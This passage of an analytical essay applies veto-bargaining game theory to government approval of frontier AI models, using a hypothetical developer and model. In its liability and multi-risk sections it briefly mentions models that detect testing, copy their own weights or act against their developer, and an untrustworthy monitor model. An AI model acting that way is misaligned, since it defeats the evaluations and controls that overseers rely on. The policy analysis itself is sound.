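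Averages can be misleading when the harm is permanent. A regulator could follow the rule every time, approve 100 models that each carry an independent 0.9% chance of disaster, and face about a 60% chance of at least one disaster. The benefits of the other models might make up for a loss that society could absorb, but not for a disaster that ended the chance to enjoy those benefits.

Finally, the rule compares approval with permanent refusal and ignores the option of waiting. Suppose that a new test will show for certain in three months whether Tern is dangerous, and that the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth. If the chance of danger is 0.45%, approval now is worth 0.55 on average. Waiting is worth about 0.90, because Marlow will almost certainly release Tern later, and the test will prevent the disaster if Tern is dangerous. Approving now is better only if the chance of danger is below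 about 0.1%, a tenth of the original limit.

That example favors waiting because it assumes a perfect test, and real tests are never perfect. If nobody is developing a better test, delay loses a tenth of the benefit and the regulator learns nothing. A regulator that wants to wait should therefore be able to name what it expects to learn. OpenAI's pause in August meets that condition. According to Help Net Security, the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

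### Combining tests with liability

The B/H rule takes the model as given, but a developer chooses what to build knowing how the regulator will decide. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study that choice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, nobody knows in advance how much harm a new algorithm will do to people other than its developer. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society. But when testing is cheap, combining mandatory tests with liability for the harm comes close, even if the law caps that liability.

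Approval falls short because the developer chooses which version to build. In a hypothetical example, a cautious version of Tern would earn Marlow 5 and do an expected 1 of harm to others, for a net benefit of 4. A bolder version would earn 7 and do an expected 5 of harm, for a net benefit of 2. Once Marlow has built the bolder version, a regulator that can only accept or refuse it will accept, because a net benefit of 2 is better than none. Marlow therefore builds the bolder version, which earns it more, although the cautious one would be better for society.

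If Marlow had to pay for the harm, it would keep 4 from the cautious version and 2 from the bold one, so it would choose the cautious one. This incentive weakens if the harm could exceed what Marlow can pay. Testing helps by finding some of the worst cases before release, while the damage is still small enough for Marlow to cover.

The result depends on the tests being cheap and informative. If dangerous models can detect when they are being tested, more of the harm will appear only after release, when Marlow may be unable to pay for it. The regulator would then have to rely on its veto again.

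## Predicting the outcome when one safety question is at stake

A regulator with a veto influences what developers propose, because developers do not want to waste an application. A simple game gives an estimate of this influence. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the game to study local public spending in the United States. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can approve or reject but not amend. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback budget fixed by law, which might be last year's figure or nothing.

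### The proposal game

Marlow can take the superintendent's place and the regulator the voters'. Suppose they disagree only about the strength of Tern's safeguards, on a scale from 0 (no safeguards) to 100 (Tern stays unreleased). A 20 might mean general access with light filtering, a 60 access for vetted customers only, and an 80 access for a handful of security firms. Marlow's ideal, d, is 20 and the regulator's ideal, r, is 70. Each side's loss from an outcome is the distance between that outcome and its ideal, and each knows the other's ideal. The game has three steps:

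1. The law sets a fallback, q.
2. Marlow proposes a level of safeguards, x.
3. The regulator accepts x, or vetoes it and q takes effect.

The regulator accepts any x that is no further from 70 than q is. Its acceptance set therefore runs from r − |q − r| to r + |q − r|, within the limits of the scale. Marlow proposes the level in that set closest to its own ideal, so as long as d is below r, the outcome is

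x* = max(d, r − |q − r|)

If a veto keeps Tern unreleased (q = 100), the fallback is 30 points from the regulator's ideal, so the regulator will accept anything from 40 up, and Marlow proposes 40. If Marlow may release Tern on its own terms despite a veto (q = 20), the outcome is 20. If a veto leads to a preset restricted release (q = 60), the regulator accepts nothing below 60, and the outcome is 60.

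The last column of the table gives the outcome if the regulator makes the proposal and Marlow can only accept or refuse.

| Fallback | What the regulator accepts | Outcome if Marlow proposes | Outcome if the regulator proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern withheld (100) | 40 to 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Preset restricted release (60) | 60 to 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Release on Marlow's terms (20) | 20 to 100 | 20 | 20 |

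### Why a total ban can be a weak threat

The regulator does worse when its veto brings a total ban than when it brings a moderate restriction, because the regulator doesn't want a ban either. It would like the public to have Tern with fairly strong safeguards, and withholding Tern misses that ideal by 30 points. Marlow can therefore offer an outcome that misses by 30 points in the other direction. Marlow would lose far more from a ban than the regulator would, but the regulator can't take advantage of this because it can neither make a counter-offer nor commit to refusing.

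Romer and Rosenthal found the same effect in budgets. The worse the fallback is for voters, the more the official can get them to approve. They applied this to "zero-base" budgeting, a reform under which a government programme would start each review with no guaranteed money. Its supporters hoped to control spending, but few legislators would let an important programme fall to zero, so the agency running it could ask for more. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a fallback above zero would control the budget better for such programmes.

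However, a moderate fallback can be worse for the regulator than a ban. Suppose Tern is so dangerous that the regulator's ideal is 95. Marlow then has to propose 90 if the fallback is a ban, but only 60 if it is a restricted release. With these numbers, the regulator does better with the ban whenever its ideal is above 80. A legislature might therefore keep the ban as the fallback for the models it fears most and make a restricted release the fallback for the rest. It would also need to decide whether the regulator may propose terms. If the regulator can propose terms and its ideal is 70, it gets 70 when the fallback is a ban, but only 60 when the fallback is a restricted release.

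There is some evidence that fallbacks matter in practice. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews research on the US president's veto. One study of government spending found that the veto gave presidents considerable power to cut budgets but much less power to raise them. The game predicts this if a veto leaves an agency with little money, because Congress would not fear a veto from a president who wanted to spend more. A regulator that wants stronger safeguards is in the same weak position if the fallback is release on the developer's terms.

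The exact figure of 40 deserves less trust. In laboratory experiments on a related game, one player offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Cameron and McCarty report that proposers usually offer more than the theory predicts, and that people sometimes refuse small offers. A regulator might likewise reject 40 because it feels exploited, so a prudent Marlow would offer somewhat more. But Cameron and McCarty note that dividing money differs from bargaining over a policy, and in 2004 they knew of almost no experiments on veto games.

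### Why regulators refuse anything

When both sides know each other's ideals, the regulator never uses its veto, because Marlow never proposes anything that the regulator would refuse. The veto still moves the outcome from 20 to 40. Cameron and McCarty therefore warn against judging a veto's strength by how often its holder uses it. An agency that approved every application might be willing to approve anything, or developers might have adjusted every proposal to satisfy it.

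Refusals occur in the game once Marlow is unsure how strict the regulator is. Suppose the fallback is a ban and the regulator's ideal is 70 with probability p, and otherwise 90. The stricter regulator is only 10 points from its ideal when Tern is withheld, so it accepts nothing below 80. Marlow can play safe and propose 80, which either regulator would accept, for a certain loss of 60. Or it can propose 40. Its loss is then 20 if the regulator accepts and 80 if the regulator vetoes, so on average it loses

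20p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 60p

This is less than 60 when p is above 1/3. If Marlow thinks the two regulators are equally likely, it will therefore propose 40, and the regulator will refuse half the time. Marlow and the strict regulator would both have preferred safeguards of 85 to the ban that follows a refusal, but Marlow did not know which regulator it faced.

Refusals become more likely as the developer's and regulator's ideals move apart. A more cautious developer, with an ideal of 50, would risk proposing 50 only if p were above 2/5. One with an ideal of 80 could propose 80 without risk, because either regulator would accept it.

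The June 2026 order against Fable 5 may have followed a misjudgement of this kind. David Sacks said that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, and it may have done so because it expected officials to be lenient. But the order may instead have been a reprisal. The game leaves out that possibility because both of its players care only about safeguards.

Cameron and McCarty describe another kind of veto that involves no mistake, the "blame game", in which Congress passes a bill it knows the president will veto, in order to make him look extreme to voters. The tactic makes sense only if voters are unsure of the president's views and Congress cares less about the policy than he does. A developer campaigning to weaken the regulator might similarly file a popular but inadequate plan and publicise the refusal.

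### Threats and published standards

A regulator whose ideal is either 70 or 90 cannot prevent a mistaken proposal by telling Marlow in advance how strict it is. If its ideal is 70, it would get 40 by telling the truth and 80 by claiming to be strict, and it prefers 80, which is only 10 points from its ideal. The regulator would therefore claim to be strict whichever ideal it had, and Marlow would learn nothing from the claim.

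Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, showed that talk can still work in some circumstances. It helps if some regulators like Marlow's ideal well enough to say so. Suppose Marlow thinks there is a 40% chance that the regulator's ideal is 40, a 10% chance that it is 55, and a 50% chance that it is 90. If the regulator refuses Marlow's proposal, the result is a ban. Without talk, Marlow would propose 20. A regulator at 40 or 55 would accept and one at 90 would refuse, so Marlow's expected loss would be 40.

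Suppose the regulator speaks before Marlow makes a proposal. If its ideal is 40, it prefers 20 to 80, so it has no reason to sound tough and tells Marlow to go ahead. The other two types of regulator threaten a veto. After hearing a threat, Marlow puts the chance that the regulator is the strict one at 50 in 60, or 83%, and proposes 80. Listening lowers Marlow's expected loss to 36. The regulator with an ideal of 55 was bluffing, because it would have accepted 20, but the bluff gets it 80, which it prefers.

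Matthews proved that such talk can produce at most two different proposals, the proposer's favourite and a compromise. Oddly, only the compromise is ever vetoed. This is because a regulator that tells Marlow to go ahead will accept Marlow's favourite proposal, while one that wants Tern withheld altogether will threaten a veto and then reject even the compromise.

Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, compared this theory with 443 cases of bargaining between presidents and Congress from 1945 to 1992. Presidents threatened to veto 106 of the bills. Congress made some concession on 63 of these, gave in completely on 10 and conceded nothing on 33. These figures probably understate how well threats worked. The researchers deliberately included many vetoed bills in the sample, and presidents vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress conceded nothing.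 The study also left out bills that never passed. As *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* points out, a president may make a threat to block a bill rather than to improve it. A regulator's warning could have the same effect on a developer, which might quietly decide not to apply.

Publishing a standard can do more than a threat if the regulator would pay a price for breaking it. Return to the case where Marlow knows that the regulator's ideal is 70 and the fallback is a ban. The regulator announces that it will refuse anything below 70, and going back on this would cost it k points in embarrassment or legal trouble. It would then accept a lower proposal x only if

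(70 − x) + k ≤ 30

so Marlow has to propose at least 40 + k. If k is 10, the outcome is 50. If k is 30 or more, the regulator gets its ideal. A standard that officials can waive without anyone noticing leaves the outcome at 40.

Cameron and colleagues also tested Ingberman and Yao's theory of this kind, in which a president pays a penalty for breaking a threat. The theory fitted the record poorly. It predicts that a president who has threatened a veto will sign the bill only if Congress gives in completely, but presidents signed after partial concessions in an estimated 53% of the cases with a threat. A legislature that wants developers to believe a published standard should therefore make it harder for officials to depart from it, for instance by requiring them to publish their reasons for each departure or by letting a court review the departure.

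Officials may prefer to keep the standard vague. A regulator with an ideal of 70 does better if Marlow thinks it is probably strict, because Marlow then proposes 80 instead of 40. This advantage is a possible reason for secrecy besides protecting classified tests, but there is no evidence that it motivated the White House to keep its 2026 framework unpublished.

### Offering a menu

Marlow can also respond to uncertainty by offering the regulator a choice. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the regulator's ideal is 70 and a 60% chance that it is 90, again with a ban as the fallback. Marlow files two plans for Tern, one with safeguards of 60 and one with safeguards of 80. A regulator whose ideal is 90 picks 80. A regulator whose ideal is 70 likes both plans equally, and under the game's rules it breaks ties in Marlow's favor, so it picks 60.

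| What Marlow files | Marlow's expected loss | Loss if the regulator's ideal is 70 | Loss if the regulator's ideal is 90 | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 only | 60 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 40 only | 56 | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| A choice of 60 or 80 | 52 | 10 | 10 | None |

If Marlow could file only one plan, it would offer 40 and risk a veto. Filing both plans is better for Marlow and leaves neither regulator worse off, unless Marlow is more than 50% sure that the regulator is the less strict one. In that case, Marlow does better by offering 40 alone.

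Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, studied the best menu when the veto holder's ideal could lie anywhere. Suppose Marlow thinks the regulator's ideal is most likely to be near 100 and becomes steadily less likely towards 20. Marlow should then let the regulator choose any level of safeguards from 20 to 100. A regulator whose ideal lies in that range gets what it wants, even though Marlow wrote the menu. If the likelihood instead rises steadily towards 20, Marlow should offer only 20. In many intermediate cases, the best menu runs from 20 up to some ceiling.

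Developers give a regulator more choice if they think it is likely to disagree with them, because they don't need to offer alternatives to a sympathetic one. Kartik and colleagues also found that a more risk-averse proposer offers a wider choice, so a company that could not survive a refusal might file more plans than a richer one.

An approval law could make menus easy to offer by letting one application contain several release plans, such as general API access, access for vetted customers and access for security firms only. Officials would have more to review, but they would not have to refuse one plan before seeing the next. The advantage depends on Marlow sticking to its menu, because a regulator that expects a better offer after a refusal has a reason to reject every plan.

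### Reputation across several models

A regulator that will deal with Marlow again can use a refusal to appear strict. Suppose Marlow plans to submit two equally important models, and the regulator's ideal, which is the same for both, is equally likely to be 70 or 90. Each time, refusing Marlow's proposal results in a ban. If Marlow proposes 40 for the first model, a regulator with an ideal of 70 loses nothing by refusing, because 40 and a ban are equally bad for it. If the refusal convinces Marlow that the regulator is strict, Marlow will propose 80 for the second model, which is 20 points closer to the regulator's ideal than 40 is.

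Marlow can prevent this bluff by proposing 60 for the first model. A regulator with an ideal of 70 then does as well by accepting as by bluffing. But its acceptance reveals how lenient it is, so Marlow proposes only 40 for the second model. Cameron and McCarty describe a similar "honeymoon" in American politics, in which Congress accommodates a new president at first and demands more later. Studies have found signs of this when different parties control Congress and the presidency.

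The same pattern would be awkward for AI, since later models tend to be more capable. A regulator would presumably want more safety as the danger grew, but developers would still know how much it had conceded in earlier approvals. Other companies can also learn from refusals, as OpenAI may have from the order against Fable 5.

### Applying again after a refusal

If Marlow already knows the regulator's ideal, letting it resubmit Tern doesn't change the outcome. Cameron and McCarty report Primo's proof of this result for repeated proposals. Resubmission matters when Marlow is uncertain about the regulator's ideal, because Marlow can learn from a refusal and the regulator knows this.

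*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who can keep making proposals indefinitely. To illustrate its result, suppose instead that the regulator's ideal is 50 with a probability of 80% and otherwise 70, and that the fallback is still a ban. If Marlow could apply only once, it would propose 20. A regulator with an ideal of 50 would accept and one with an ideal of 70 would refuse, so Marlow's expected loss would be 16. Its loss would be 20 if it proposed 40, which either regulator would accept.

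If Marlow can apply again, the lenient regulator may refuse 20 because it knows a refusal will tempt Marlow to propose 40, which the regulator likes much more. When delay does little harm to either side, a developer that starts low and makes concessions does no better than if it had proposed 40 at once. Being able to apply again therefore raises Marlow's expected loss from 16 to 20.

Ali and colleagues found a way round this, which they call "leapfrogging". Marlow first proposes a very cautious plan, just above 80. The stricter regulator accepts, since this is much closer to its ideal than a ban. The lenient one refuses, because it expects Marlow to propose 20 next, and 20 is slightly closer to its ideal of 50 than the cautious plan is. After a refusal, Marlow knows the regulator is lenient, so Marlow has no reason to offer more than 20. The expected loss for Marlow is about 12, less than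 with a single application.

This tactic seems unlikely to work for AI approvals. It requires a regulator to refuse a plan for having too many safeguards, and a safety law would probably give officials no grounds for that. Developers are more likely to start with a bold plan and add safeguards after each refusal, which favours the regulator. But this also harms the public, because officials may refuse an acceptable plan to get a better one, and people go without the model in the meantime.

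Cameron and McCarty's review suggests that such refusals will be most common for important models. Congress is likely to revive a major bill after a veto but may drop a minor one, so a president risks less by vetoing the major bill. A regulator could likewise expect Marlow to resubmit its flagship model, but Marlow might never resubmit a small research model.

A waiting period before resubmission would discourage tactical refusals, because the regulator would also have to wait for the benefits of release. But a very long wait would make each application close to a final offer, and Marlow could again use the threat of a ban to get weaker safeguards accepted. Ali and colleagues found that even with the rules fixed, the game can have several stable outcomes, some much better for the proposer than others. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. A new regulator's first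 few decisions could therefore have a lasting effect, since developers would learn from them whether a refusal was final or meant to draw a better offer.

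## Testing the model when several risks are at stake

Rating Tern's safeguards on a single scale lumps all its dangers together. Tern might help someone break into computers or make a pathogen, and it might also act against Marlow's instructions, which is known as loss of control. Few safeguards address all three risks. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological viruses will not stop Tern from copying its weights. Marlow can therefore guard well against one risk but poorly against another, and a regulator with a single veto has to accept or refuse the combination.

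### One veto over two risks

The model now has two scales, one for cyber risk and one for biological risk. On each, 0 still means no safeguards, and 100 means that nobody outside Marlow can use Tern in that area. The regulator's ideal is (70, 70), with the cyber figure first. Marlow's is (20, 60), because it worries about biological risk almost as much as the regulator does but wants to sell Tern widely as a coding tool. A veto keeps Tern unreleased, which is (100, 100). Each side's loss is the straight-line distance between the outcome and its ideal.

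The ban is 42.4 points from the regulator's ideal, so the regulator accepts any plan within a circle of that radius around (70, 70). Marlow's ideal is 51.0 points away, just outside the circle. Marlow proposes the nearest plan inside it, which lies on the line between the two ideals:

(70, 70) + (42.4 / 51.0) × (−50, −10) ≈ (28.4, 61.7)

If cyber risk were the only question, the regulator would refuse anything below 40. It accepts 28.4 here because the biology half of the plan is good and a veto would lose both halves. Stronger biology safeguards lower the minimum the regulator will accept for cyber, but by less and less. That minimum is 40 when biology safeguards are at 40, 32.6 when they are at 50, 28.8 at 60, and 27.6 at the regulator's ideal of 70.

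If the regulator can veto each half separately, the one-dimensional formula gives 40 for cyber and 60 for biology. The regulator's loss falls from 42.4 to 31.6, and Marlow's rises from 8.6 to 20. Whatever the numbers, as long as both sides know each other's ideals, Marlow never does worse with a package and the regulator never does better. This is because a plan that is at least as good as the fallback on each risk is also at least as good overall, but a plan can be at least as good overall and still be worse on one risk.

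Adding loss of control weakens the package further. Suppose the regulator's ideal for this risk is 70 and Marlow's is 60. A ban is now 30 points from the regulator's ideal on each of three risks, a combined distance of 52.0. Marlow's favourite plan, (20, 60, 60), is exactly as far from that ideal, so the regulator accepts it. Cyber safeguards fall from 28.4 to 20 because officials added a risk on which the two sides almost agree. Deciding each risk separately would keep them at 40.

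### A fallback for each risk

The regulator can decide on each risk separately only if a refusal disables the capability concerned and leaves the others on sale. If refusing the biology plan keeps all of Tern off the market, the regulator must again choose between approving the whole package and banning the model.

On a hosted model, Marlow could block all questions about dangerous biology, or stop Tern from writing code that attacks other systems. Such filters also block harmless requests, as the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 did. Loss of control cannot be filtered in this way because it is not tied to a subject. The nearest equivalent is probably to take away Tern's tools and its permission to work unsupervised, which would remove much of its value to customers. If Marlow publishes the weights, it cannot guarantee that any of these restrictions will stay in place, because users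 can remove them, so it has to consider every risk together when deciding whether to publish.

Separate decisions can also go wrong when the right answer on one risk depends on the answer on another. Suppose Marlow could either check every customer's identity or filter every request, and either would be enough for both risks. The biology reviewers might demand identity checks and the cyber reviewers filters, leaving customers with both burdens. In *A Problem with Referendums*, Lacy and Niou (2000) found that in such cases, majority votes taken issue by issue can produce the combination that every voter ranks last. Voting on the issues in sequence prevents that extreme result, because voters know the earlier results when they cast later votes. Their work concerns referendums, but officials could easily do the same by settling the biology plan first and giving it to the cyber reviewers before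 they decide.

### Minimums and combined scores

A regulator that can commit to a published standard can also choose between setting a minimum score for each risk and setting a pass mark for the total. Suppose the combined rule requires an average of at least 55, or 110 in total. Marlow starts from (20, 60), so it needs another 30 points. The smallest change on the distance scale that gains them is to add 15 to each score, so Marlow files (35, 75).

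| Rule | Marlow's plan (cyber, biology) | Regulator's loss | Marlow's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One veto over the package | 28.4, 61.7 | 42.4 | 8.6 |
| A minimum of 40 for each risk | 40, 60 | 31.6 | 20.0 |
| An average of at least 55 | 35, 75 | 35.4 | 21.2 |

Both sides do better here with the minimums than with the average. Under the average, Marlow has to spend half its effort on biology, where its plan was already close to what the regulator wanted, and it ends up going past the regulator's ideal there.

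A combined score makes more sense when the risks add up to one total and a point of protection prevents the same amount of harm whichever risk it applies to. The developer can then find the cheapest way to reduce the total. A combined score is a poor rule when an attacker can choose between routes, because someone who wants to do damage with Tern will choose the route with the weaker safeguard.

Minimums run into trouble when one safeguard affects two risks in opposite directions. Suppose Marlow uses a second copy of Tern to watch customers' sessions and cut off hackers. The more freedom this monitor has to act, the better it protects against cyberattacks, but the more damage it could do if Tern itself were untrustworthy. Let s be the monitor's freedom, from 0 to 100, and suppose that

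cyber score = 40 + s/2

control score = 80 − s/2

A minimum of 65 for cyber requires s to be at least 50, while the same minimum for control requires s to be at most 30, so Tern can meet either minimum but not both. The regulator would have to refuse (60, 60), which is only 14 points from its ideal, and accept a ban, which is 42 points away. Officials should therefore check that some real design can meet all the minimums before publishing them. They could also set the minimums low, to rule out dangerous neglect of any one risk, and use a combined score to judge designs that meet them.

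### Several agencies with vetoes

The regulator may also be several agencies. Lutnick wanted more of them to sign off before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, and an agency whose signature is necessary has a veto. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares governments by their "veto players", the people or bodies who must agree to a change. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that could pass, but cannot enlarge it. Moving the players' positions further apart along the same line has a similar effect.

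Suppose the fallback is a preset restricted release at (60, 60), a trade agency's ideal is (40, 40), and a security agency's ideal is (80, 80). Each ideal is 28.3 points from the fallback, in opposite directions, so the two agencies' acceptance sets touch only at the fallback. Any other plan Marlow proposes is worse than the fallback for at least one agency and cannot pass.

If the fallback is a ban, the deadlock disappears. The security agency accepts any plan within 28.3 points of its ideal. The trade agency dislikes a ban so much that it accepts all of those plans too, so its veto makes no difference. The position of the fallback can matter as much as the number of agencies. A moderate fallback often helps a single regulator, but it can become almost permanent when two agencies prefer policies on either side of it.

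Tsebelis takes no general view on whether making change difficult is good, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. Before release, extra vetoes keep models off the market. Once a model is in use, it stays in use by default, so requiring the same agencies to agree on a stop order would make the model harder to withdraw rather than protect the public.

How an agency decides also matters. An agency run by one administrator has a single ideal plan. A commission that decides by majority can accept plans somewhat further from its central position than the fallback is, because different majorities support different plans. Tsebelis shows that three divided bodies may leave room for change where three individuals in the same positions would block any change. These results indicate only which plans could pass. A more specific prediction requires knowing who proposes and who responds,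 as the textbook chapter *Veto Players* notes.

### Boards that decide by majority

A legislature could avoid deadlock by having one board decide by majority vote. When several risks are at stake, this gives considerable power to whoever chooses what the board votes on next.

A hypothetical board has three members: a cyber specialist whose ideal is (90, 40), a biologist whose ideal is (40, 90), and a generalist whose ideal is (40, 40). The board starts with a draft plan for Tern at (50, 50). Marlow may offer amendments one at a time, and each member votes for the current plan or the amended one, whichever is closer to their ideal.

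| Vote | Current plan | Amendment | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50, 50 | 79, 79 | Cyber specialist, biologist |
| Second | 79, 79 | 2, 79 | Biologist, generalist |
| Third | 2, 79 | 2, 2 | Cyber specialist, generalist |

After three votes, Tern has almost no safeguards, and every member is much worse off than under the draft. (2, 2) would have lost by three votes to none if Marlow had put it directly against (50, 50).

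*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that the problem in this example is general. When a majority votes over several dimensions, whoever controls the agenda can generally lead the voters from almost any starting point to almost any other, including outcomes that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

The theorem depends on conditions that a real board could deny Marlow, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) set out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The agenda setter must know every member's preferences and be free to propose big swings in policy. Members must vote without looking ahead and support even very small improvements. In the example, nobody who voted for an amendment gained as much as one point from it. The simplest protection is to hold the final vote between the surviving plan and the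 fallback. If the fallback is a ban, both specialists prefer it to (2, 2), and Marlow's scheme fails. Feld and colleagues also find that when members' views are fairly balanced around a centre, moving policy away from it usually takes a long or erratic agenda.

Looking ahead does not always protect the members. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies how members divide something of value under rules that give no single member a veto. With enough rounds, the agenda setter gets close to its favourite outcome wherever the process starts. Three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. A safety board is not dividing a prize, so the result would apply mainly if Marlow could offer its members benefits, such as early access for their agencies.

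An applicant can also exploit majority voting by splitting up its application. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) gives an example with three voters and three policies. Each voter gains 3 from one policy, a different one for each voter, and loses 2 from each of the others. Every policy fails on its own, and all three fail as a single bill. But the proposer can halve each policy and pair the halves into three bills. Two voters support each bill, because each of them gains 1.5 from one half and loses 1 from the other. All three bills pass, so all three policies take effect in full, and every voter ends up 1 point worse off.

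Marlow might try something similar by splitting a release by feature and customer group. Requiring unanimity would block this. Câmara and Eguia also show that when voters rank the policies in the same order, a limit of one bill harms none of them. For a board, the equivalent limit would be one application covering the whole release.

This does not contradict the case for deciding each risk separately, because in that case the law fixes the division, not the applicant. Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) responded to McKelvey's problem by considering votes on one dimension at a time. If the board voted that way, and members' views on one risk did not depend on the other, the middle ideal, which is 40 for both risks here, would win on each, and the order of votes would no longer matter. But the generalist would get exactly what he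 wanted, and each specialist would lose on the subject he or she knew best. Giving each specialist a veto over one risk would avoid that but lead to more refusals.

### Which assumptions frontier decisions meet

All these predictions come from theorems and invented figures, and none of the researchers tested them on AI regulators. The predictions' value depends on how closely real decisions match the model's assumptions.

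The model assumes that preferences are known, but officials had published no standard for the US decisions of 2026, so its exact figures do not apply to them. Marlow will still move towards what it expects the regulator to want, but a package is no longer sure to be its best choice. Suppose Marlow misjudges the regulator on biology. Under separate decisions, it loses biology and keeps the rest, ending at (40, 100) with a loss of 44.7. With a package, it loses everything, and its loss is 89.4.

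Chen and Eraslan (2012), in *Informational Loss in Bundled Bargaining*, found this disadvantage and a second one in a model of legislators who bargain over an ideological question and a sum of money. When the two are bundled, a legislator has more reason to exaggerate his opposition to get a better offer, so the proposer may learn less from what the legislator says. This loss of information alone can make bundling worse for the proposer. A regulator might similarly exaggerate its worries about biological risk if it expected Marlow to offer concessions on cyber risk in response.

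A statute could specify the fallback, but the White House's refusal over Mythos left it unclear. Suppose the regulator thinks a court might reverse its veto, so that a refusal is equally likely to lead to a ban or to release on Marlow's terms. Its average loss from refusing is then 46.7 instead of 42.4, and Marlow can get (24.2, 60.8) accepted as a package. The prediction that a worse fallback leads to weaker safeguards still holds under this uncertainty.

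Verifiable terms are harder to secure, because a model that behaves well in tests may not do so afterwards. A regulator that cannot judge a plan has to ask why the developer chose it. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study this suspicion in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. In their example, a proposer submits one of eight possible plans to a responder. A plan chosen at random would, on average, benefit both sides, but the plans that are best for the proposer harm the responder. The responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the plan it receives.

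The proposer submits a mutually beneficial plan 84% of the time, yet a responder that cannot evaluate the plan approves it only about 17% of the time. The overall approval rate, including responders that can evaluate the plan, is 34%. If the responder always approved plans it could not judge, the proposer would cheat too often for the responder's trust to make sense. Picking one of the eight plans at random would be better for both sides, raising the proposer's average gain from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03.

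This overturns the prediction that a developer can always get a plan approved if the regulator would benefit from it. It also gives Marlow a reason to help officials test Tern, since officials who know more can approve more of Marlow's plans, to the benefit of both sides. Ali and colleagues also qualify the advice to offer a menu. When the responder cannot judge the options, a broad menu can help both sides, but a narrow one may be less likely to win approval than a single proposal.

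Control over the evidence gives the developer a further advantage. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who designs the test that the veto holder will see. If the proposer expects enough disagreement, its best choice is to reveal only part of the truth, and a test with two possible results is enough. Marlow might therefore prefer a pass-or-fail test to a full report on Tern's abilities. This is a good reason for the regulator, rather than the applicant, to choose the tests.

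Frontier approval also involves more than one decision if each stage has its own gate, and the order of the gates can help the regulator. Suppose Tern is already in limited release at (85, 85) when Marlow applies for general release, and that a refusal leaves the limited release in place. Refusing would then leave the regulator only 21.2 points from its ideal, so Marlow has to propose (49.2, 65.8). If refusal meant a ban, Marlow would propose (28.4, 61.7). The rule for a single decision still works at each gate, but the fallback is whatever the previous gate allowed.

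The model has no rival developers. A real regulator may refuse Tern, but another company's comparable model could still reach the public. The rule about fallbacks still applies, but the regulator must base its calculation on the safeguards on the rival's model instead of assuming that a refusal protects the public as fully as a ban would.

The model's weakest assumption is that one distance can measure several harms. Under a ban, the public loses Tern's benefits only once, however many risks officials list, but the model counted that loss once for each risk. That is why adding loss of control let Marlow have its favourite plan. Suppose instead that a ban always counts as a loss of 30 points for the regulator. With two risks, Marlow then has to propose (40.6, 64.1) as a package, which is slightly better for the regulator than the (40, 60) it gets from separate decisions. Separate decisions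 therefore don't always favour the regulator. Marlow can still trade one risk against another, unless the regulator refuses on principle to let strength on one make up for weakness on another.

Officials may also be unable to tell whether a score of 60 for cyber safeguards is worth as much as a 60 for biology. They can often judge which of two biology plans is safer even when they can't compare either with a cyber plan. Setting a minimum for each risk requires only comparisons within that risk, while a combined score also requires comparisons between risks.

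## Setting conditions and deadlines

If Tern's safeguards are strong on biology but doubtful on hacking, the regulator can approve it with conditions rather than approve it outright or ban it. It can limit the approval to certain customers, require some functions to be switched off, cap the number of accounts, or set an expiry date. It can also make Marlow monitor how people use Tern and finish some tests after release. The public then gets part of the benefit while the evidence is still incomplete, provided that somebody checks whether Marlow keeps to the terms.

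### Types of condition

| Condition | What it reduces | How officials can check it | First response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on users | Access by likely misusers | Sample customer records; apply under a false identity | Close the accounts and stop new sign-ups |
| Limit on capabilities | Harm in one field, such as hacking | Attack the filters, partly with unpublished methods | Switch off the function until the filters pass |
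| Limit on scale | Total harm before anyone notices a fault | Meter accounts and requests | Cut use back to the limit |
| Limit on time | The life of a mistaken approval | Look at the calendar | Block use until Marlow obtains a renewal |
| Monitoring | The delay between an incident and a response | Stage fake incidents and see whether Marlow reports them | Fine Marlow and halt growth |
| Further tests | Doubt about the original decision | Set dates for starting and finishing each test | Halt growth until the results arrive |

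A limit on users works only if Marlow can verify who they are. Anthropic could not do this when the June order excluded foreign nationals. Officials also need to publish the criteria for access. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access under the government's informal process, which had no published eligibility rules. She expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate access.

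Regulators who limit scale need to choose carefully what to count. A single account may belong to a company that serves a million people through its own app, so a cap on accounts should come with a cap on requests. A time limit is the easiest to check, but it makes planning harder for customers who build products on Tern.

Monitoring depends on a definition of an incident, which can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Monitoring also fails once Marlow publishes the weights, because Marlow can no longer see what users do.

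Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation relies on doctors to uphold its rules, and that insurers discourage unapproved treatments by declining to pay for them. Nobody comparable stands between Marlow and its customers, so most of the evidence about compliance would come from Marlow itself. Officials therefore have a good reason to stage some incidents of their own.

### What a staged release can show

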